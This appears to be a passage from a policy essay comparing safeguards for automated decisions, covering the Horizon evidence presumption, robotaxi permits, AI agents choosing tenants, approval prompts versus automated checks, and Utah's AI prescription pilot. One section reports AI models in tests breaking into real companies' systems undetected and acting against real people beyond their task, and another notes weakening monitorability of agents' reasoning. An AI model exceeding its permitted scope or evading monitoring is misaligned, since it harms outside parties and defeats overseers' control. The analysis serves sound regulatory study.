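A smaller group is still waiting, from branches that used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks, before Horizon. When Beamish first raised Capture's faults, the Post Office had no information on the program, and campaigners had to reconstruct how it worked from what former users remembered or had kept. A right to challenge is little use if nobody keeps the records long enough. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reports that the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court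 of Appeal in March 2026, with the Post Office opposing the appeal. The defendant had died, and her elderly husband was continuing the case.

### Reform of the presumption in 2026

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* invited views on the presumption in January 2025. The ministry wanted any change to cover only evidence that software generates, such as a Horizon balance, not evidence that a device records, such as a photograph. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that in February 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion".

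Peers tried to change the law by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. An amendment in February would have reinstated section 69. Baroness Chakrabarti's more careful version in March would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or that nobody could reasonably challenge. In all other cases, the court would have had to be reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable.

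Governments of both parties have resisted such changes because almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes one former minister's warning of "unnecessary delays". This objection is good against section 69 but weak against Chakrabarti's amendment. If prosecutors used computer records in 1,000 cases and defendants had reasonable grounds to dispute them in 20, section 69 would require proof in all 1,000 and the amendment in 20. Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt".

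Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the responsible minister indicated that she would rather change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how trials run. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. It approved some draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as a way to encourage compliance with existing conditions for hearsay evidence, which is a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption.

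Even those changes are late. The committee made its next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, on 29 June, and they don't change the part on hearsay. The presumption therefore appears to be still in force in December 2026, seven years after the High Court ruled on Horizon's bugs. Baroness Kidron asked the minister how someone can make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against her, and neither the draft changes nor the presumption solves that problem.

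### Permits for driverless cars

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment in force since July 2022 treats an automated system as meeting that requirement if it complies with national law. The United States belongs to a 1949 treaty that also requires a driver, but several states allowed driverless cars on their roads anyway.

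California requires a permit in place of a driver, and its Department of Motor Vehicles grants permission in stages. A company first tests its cars with a human at the wheel, then without one, and finally offers them to the public. The company must carry insurance or an equivalent guarantee of $5 million, and since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required reports of crashes that involve automated driving. Staged permission might also suit AI agents.

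Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further on responsibility. The government may authorise a self-driving car only if it meets safety principles that aim for driving at least as safe as a careful and competent human's. The UK GDPR sets no such standard for automated decisions. While the car drives itself, the company behind it is responsible for its behaviour. The person in the driving seat is not criminally responsible for how it drives, and so does not become a moral crumple zone. The act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold it. Under an earlier act, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the 2024 act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so its results are not yet known.

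### Two permits in California

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi dragged her as it pulled over, seriously injuring her. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). KQED reported in *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* that the department acted on safety concerns and because Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise grounded all its driverless cars within days of the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

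Cruise's suspension followed a serious injury. Three years later the DMV acted against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, before anyone was hurt. Waymo's cars had been driving into construction zones, including 13 times in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May 2026. The company paused its freeway rides, recalled thousands of cars in June to fix the software, and later resumed the rides. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

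On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). To return, it must prove that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

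The restriction on Waymo came six days after the first of the two November incidents, and no passenger or road worker had to file a complaint. The Dutch authority took more than five years to investigate and fine Uber for suspending drivers automatically. Uber can contest its fine for years, but Waymo loses freeway fares every day until it satisfies the DMV, which gives it a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

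Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that safeguards work better when they do not depend on the affected person, but it is not decisive. The DMV says that Waymo's earlier fixes had failed to stop the incursions, even after months of reports and a recall. The Cruise case showed that a regulator still needs honest information from the company. The number of errors the DMV has missed is also unknown, as is the number of weak wiretap applications judges have approved.

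A suspension can also do harm. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites company figures that Waymo's cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. If the 82% held on freeways, human drivers would have 100 injury crashes on journeys where Waymo's cars would have 18. But that figure is an average of past crashes over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it may not reflect the risk to a road crew when a robotaxi drives inside its barriers. The DMV's narrow order was a sensible compromise because it left the cars on ordinary streets.

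### Who acts, who knows and who pays

| | Wiretaps | Computer evidence | Driverless cars in California | Automated decisions in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act for the safeguard to work | A judge, before the wiretap | The defendant | The company and the DMV | The refused person |
| Who holds the evidence | The police | The prosecutor or its software supplier | The company, but police and bystanders see many errors | The organisation |
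| Who bears the cost of an error | The person overheard | The defendant, then taxpayers | The injured person, then the company or its insurer | The refused person |
| Can anyone withdraw permission? | A judge can end one wiretap | No, a court can only reject evidence in one case | Yes, for a whole fleet at once | The ICO can order an organisation to stop, but no permit exists to suspend |

Britain's treatment of automated decisions most resembles the treatment of computer evidence. In both, the person harmed by an error has to start the correction, and the organisation that benefits from the system keeps the records. The ICO's powers are one difference, but it could use them only after discovering the problem.

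The safeguard for driverless cars differs from the presumption on all four questions, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters most. The DMV could make little use of its power to suspend a fleet if it never heard about incidents, and reports alone did not keep Waymo out of construction zones. The evidence favours combining incident reports with the power to suspend.

### Where the comparisons break down

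A judge considers each wiretap before it starts, which is closer to the human involvement that a ban demands than to a review after a complaint. Judges can do this because police ask for only a few thousand wiretaps a year and spend tens of thousands of dollars on each, whereas a lender can refuse 100,000 people for almost nothing. Wiretaps must also be secret, so the police cannot ask a suspect for her side beforehand, but a lender can ask an applicant about a default before refusing her.

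Horizon only supplied evidence in criminal trials, where courts made the decisions and the stakes were far higher than in most automated decisions. These differences make the warning stronger, because subpostmasters had a public hearing, a prosecutor with a duty of disclosure, and a standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a refused borrower has none of these. She can sometimes disprove an error with her own papers, such as a receipt, but if the fault lies in how the system weighs her data, she is in the same position as the subpostmasters.

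Driverless cars make mistakes in public, so a passer-by can film a car entering a closed road and the DMV can learn of the error from the video. A wrongly refused loan looks just like a correctly refused one, so a regulator would need to have a sample of cases decided afresh to find the errors.

California also has only a handful of robotaxi companies to supervise, while a British regulator would have to license lenders, employers, landlords and public authorities. When the DMV stops a fleet, passengers can take a taxi, but if a regulator stopped a benefits agency's only system, every claimant would wait, including those the system would have paid correctly the same day. A power to suspend automated decisions would therefore need to be as narrow as the freeway order, for example by stopping refusals while approvals continue.

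## Applying bans and safeguards to AI agents

Bans and safeguard regimes both assume that a machine makes a decision about someone at a particular moment, and that a human takes part or reviews it later. An AI agent carries out a task through many actions, such as reading messages, writing replies and paying for things. It can cause someone to lose a home even if none of those actions looks like a refusal.

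### One flat and 200 applicants

Suppose a letting firm tells an AI agent to find a tenant for a flat at £900 a month, and 200 people apply. The agent asks for proof of income, ranks the applicants, invites ten to a viewing, tells the others the flat has gone, takes a deposit from the best candidate and signs the lease. The job takes three days and about 3,000 actions.

One applicant earns £600 a week, or about £2,600 a month. The agent misreads her weekly payslip as a monthly one, so she seems unable to afford the rent. It emails her in the evening to ask for a guarantor by noon the next day. She works nights and doesn't see the email until 2 p.m., after the agent has recorded that she withdrew.

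| What the safeguards assume | A refused loan | The flat |
|---|---|---|
| One identifiable decision | The refusal | A misread payslip, a short deadline and a note that she withdrew |
| A person to notify | The applicant | Nobody, because the firm's records show no refusal |
| Time to object | Weeks, since the lender can still lend | Until another applicant signs, perhaps two days |
| An outcome the firm can undo | The lender can offer the loan | Another tenant has moved in |
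| A record a reviewer can follow | A score and its factors | About 3,000 log entries |

The record may be the smallest problem. A reviewer could read the 15 or so entries about her in a few minutes, though he would also have to open the payslip to find the mistake. But nobody will ask for a review, because she thinks she missed a deadline and the firm thinks she lost interest.

A ban would not necessarily help her either. The firm might comply by having a manager approve the shortlist, but the manager would see ten good candidates and have no reason to look for others.

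Small error rates also add up over a long task. If the agent takes seven steps to handle each applicant, with an independent 1% chance of error at each step, about 14 of the 200 applicants will be affected by at least one error.

### Personal assistants on both sides

Agents of this kind are now ordinary consumer products. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers who pay $20 a month and launched them in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects.

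Much of what a personal AI assistant does affects people other than its user. For example, a parent might ask one to choose a babysitter from 20 replies. The GDPR does not cover purely personal activities, so the parent probably would not have to notify the other 19 or offer them a review. One rejection does little harm, but if thousands of parents use the same assistant and it misjudges the same sitter each time, she could lose most of her work, and nobody would have a duty to explain why.

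Assistants could also help people who have been wrongly refused something. The ICO suggests that agents could exercise people's information rights automatically. In the earlier lending example, only 10% of people with a usable notice challenged their refusal. If assistants challenged on behalf of all of them, the correction rate would rise from 4.8% to 48%. But the lender would then face 80,000 reviews instead of 8,000. At half an hour each, these would take 40,000 staff hours, close to the 50,000 needed to decide every case by hand. The lender would be very tempted to let software do the reviewing, and a smaller share of valid challenges would probably succeed.

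### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said its own models had attacked three organisations during tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026), the models entered the three companies' systems undetected. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, in which its agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

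Neither kind of law on automated decisions helps the victims much. They had not applied for anything, so nobody owed them notice, and they could not contest the break-in to a company's computers because it was not a decision about a person.

The European Commission is therefore looking to the EU's AI Act. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters) that Commission officials were already in talks with both companies by 31 July. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies. The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that it applies. Even if it does,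 the Commission has taken more than four months to reach this point, while California's DMV took six days to bar Waymo from the freeways.

Investigators also need to know what an agent did and why. Developers often monitor an agent with a second AI system that reads its actions and the text in which it plans them. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. If that continues, a letting firm's log might show that the agent ranked an applicant last but give no reliable reason.

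### Approving an agent's actions

The obvious way to keep a human involved is to make the agent ask for permission before it acts. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

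Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

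The human reviewers added almost nothing to the automated check. They stopped only six commands that it had allowed. Together, the two would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone, and missed 110.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result, since it was about to replace the requests with the automated check for most subscribers. The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also did not publish the share of safe commands that the check blocked by mistake, and the 89% means little without that figure. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these objections probably don't reverse the result.

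Anthropic says developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The table shows how long approving them would take. The last row shows the time for the letting agent, if the firm had to approve each of the agent's 3,000 actions over three days.

| Requests a day | At 5 seconds each | At 30 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
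| 200 | 17 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 83 hours |

Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. In a year of 250 working days, she sees 50 dangerous ones. If she catches 17% of those among each day's first 50 requests and 5% of the rest, she stops four. The automated check, which catches 89%, would stop 44 or 45.

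People oversee an agent better when it asks them to approve a whole plan rather than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, but they show that users are reading the plans. The letting firm could have a manager approve the agent's plan at the start. She might well object to a plan that treats anyone who misses a noon deadline as having withdrawn, and she would read one page instead of approving 3,000 actions.

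### What regulators say about agents

In its report on agentic AI, the ICO holds organisations fully responsible for how their agents use personal data, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. The ICO accepts that human oversight becomes harder as agents become more autonomous. It also doubts that end users can always be left to govern agents, so suppliers may have to build in controls before selling them. Slaughter and May lists further risks from the report, including overly broad purposes, access to more data than the task needs, and data flows so complex that people struggle to exercise their rights.

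These warnings are hard to reconcile with the 2025 British law that relaxed the rules on automated decisions. The law firm Howes Percival points out that agents make this change more important. Under the old ban, the letting firm would have needed an exception before its agent could choose a tenant alone. Now it only has to provide the four safeguards, which are of little use to an applicant whose file says she withdrew. The ICO plans to address agents in its updated guidance on automated decisions.

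Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance and to choose the checkpoints at which a human must approve its actions. This approach fits the approval data better than asking for approval before every action. However, because the framework is voluntary, a rejected tenant cannot enforce it.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think retaining overall accountability is more important than human approval. A bank's senior managers can answer for an agent that makes a million payments a day, even though no employee could check them all, but holding managers accountable afterwards does not stop a payment from going through.

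The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further, according to Crick. It recommended that a public body approve high-risk systems before anyone uses them, and it recommended a ban on very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a form of staged permission. American laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements for a pilot, and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Since January 2026, an agent from Doctronic has been able to process renewals of about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. It is not allowed to issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs.

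In Utah's pilot, a patient verifies her identity with a selfie and photo ID, and a chatbot asks about her symptoms, medical history and other drugs. If it doesn't renew the prescription, she can get a free video consultation with a doctor, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). That is a far better appeal than a refused borrower gets. But renewing a drug that is harming her is the more dangerous mistake. She is unlikely to challenge a renewal she asked for, so someone else has to look for those mistakes, which is the purpose of the pilot's three phases.

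| Phase | Patients | Check by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Later patients | Random samples |

Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describe this design for the first two phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two. If five of the 1,000 renewals were harmful, a full review could find all five, but a 10% sample would have a 59% chance of missing every one.

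The results so far cover the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the agent recommended renewal for about 720 and passed the other 280 to a doctor. The first doctor to check each recommendation agreed with about 655 of the 720 (91%). Doctors thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were overly cautious.

Doctronic prefers a higher figure, the 97% of recommended renewals that either the first doctor or a second one found appropriate. But the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so this check could only raise the figure. The doctors also work for Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review, which should have a second doctor look at some of the 655 renewals that the first one accepted.

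The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The state continued the pilot and set up a working group with the board. In August, seven months into the 12-month pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one, with a doctor authorising every renewal, so Utah has not yet shown how the agent performs alone. The state has nevertheless added pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

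About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways someone might misuse the system, but the office judged that the system's guardrails protected typical users well. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit come in later phases.

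Even if the first phase found no harm, it would provide little evidence about rare harm. If doctors find no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,250 cases with no dangerous renewal, the upper limit falls to about 0.24%, or one in 400. Whether that is low enough depends on how often doctors make the same mistake, which the pilot should also measure.

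### What a ban would cost

A ban on autonomous prescription renewals would also harm some patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, notes that high costs and a shortage of providers can stop patients from renewing their prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medication, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. His company sells autonomous renewals, and some of that difficulty is the price of the drug, which an agent does not change. But some patients surely run out of tablets while they wait for an appointment.

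Suppose 10,000 patients need a prescription renewed (the numbers here are invented). If they must see a doctor, 500 run out of medicine while they wait, and doctors wrongly renew 100 prescriptions. If an AI agent handles the renewals instead, 100 run out and it wrongly renews 200. The agent therefore prevents 400 gaps in treatment but makes 100 more bad renewals, so a ban is right only if a bad renewal does more than four times as much harm as a gap. That may be true of a drug with dangerous interactions but not of an ordinary blood-pressure tablet, which is a reason to set different rules for different drugs.

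The case against a ban is even stronger where people make more mistakes than the machine. In Anthropic's experiment, a law that banned the automated check from deciding alone and required a person to approve each command would have let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. People would also have disliked having to click through the requests.

This argument does not carry over to every task. Nobody has shown that agents choose tenants better than letting managers do.

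### Rules that suit agents

Lawmakers could reserve bans for irreversible or very grave actions. Anthropic's check, for example, is designed never to approve sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to run the command herself or leave the automatic mode. A law could likewise forbid agents to sign leases or evict tenants. Having a person sign for each flat would take the firm very little time. But the night worker had lost any chance of getting the flat long before anyone signed, and if the ban also covered turning applicants away, a manager who spent three minutes on each of the other 199 would need about ten hours per flat. A ban therefore suits actions that are rare as well as grave, such as Uber's permanent account closures.

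Limits on spending and access are inexpensive and work without human attention. Spending limits have to apply to totals, since an agent limited to £500 per purchase could still spend £16,000 on 40 purchases of £400. Limits on which accounts, websites and files an agent can reach also reduce the damage from unforeseen mistakes, and the AI Security Institute chose tighter internet access after its own incident. These limits would not help the applicant, because rejecting her costs the firm no money and is part of the agent's job.

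A delay would help her more. The firm could tell every applicant the result and the reason, then wait two days before the lease takes effect. At £900 a month, that would cost the landlord about £60 in rent. She would learn that the agent had treated her as withdrawn and could send her payslip again while the flat was still free. HMRC now does something similar when it gives parents a month to reply before it stops their child benefit. Staff act only when someone objects, so they aren't flooded with decisions to approve. But a delay works only if people read the notice, and it can't help a patient who took her last tablet this morning. Firms will also press to shorten it. Crick warns that institutions can come to treat human hesitation as a defect.

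Random audits cover people who never complain, including those whom an agent has wrongly recorded as withdrawn. An auditor who checks 300 cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of cases are wrong, but only a 26% chance if one in 1,000 is. Audits therefore work well for common mistakes but can easily miss rare disasters. The auditor should follow whole applications rather than single steps, because small errors add up. She also has to check the original documents, since the log would only repeat a wrongly recorded income.

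Liability gives companies a reason to prevent errors that no rule describes, but deciding which company should pay is difficult. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that use their systems. In the letting case, the developer is better placed to fix the misread payslip, and the firm to change the noon deadline, so each should be liable for its own part. But liability deters little if the victims don't know what happened. The applicant blames herself for missing an email, and Anthropic's agents got into three companies without anyone noticing. A duty to report incidents, like the one for driverless cars, would make liability a stronger deterrent.

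Permission could also expire unless the company produces evidence to renew it. Utah grants its waivers for one to three years, which puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas the British law lets a firm automate indefinitely until someone shows that it has broken the rules. But a state will find it hard to refuse renewal once thousands of patients rely on a service, and Pavelle says that repeat use of Doctronic's is "off the charts". The state should therefore set the standard for renewal before the pilot starts.

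The evidence must also cover the version of the system that people will use. Doctronic's other chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can tune the agent to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. If it turned all 87 of those referrals into renewals, the agent would approve about 12% more prescriptions than the version the doctors checked. A sensible rule would restart the count of checked cases after a change like that. Showing that no more than one renewal in 400 is dangerous takes about 1,200 cases with no dangerous renewals. At five minutes each, checking them would take a doctor 100 hours, which a company that hopes to serve whole states can easily pay for. A letting firm with 200 applicants per flat would need six flats to collect as many cases, so the developer should pool the results from all its customers.
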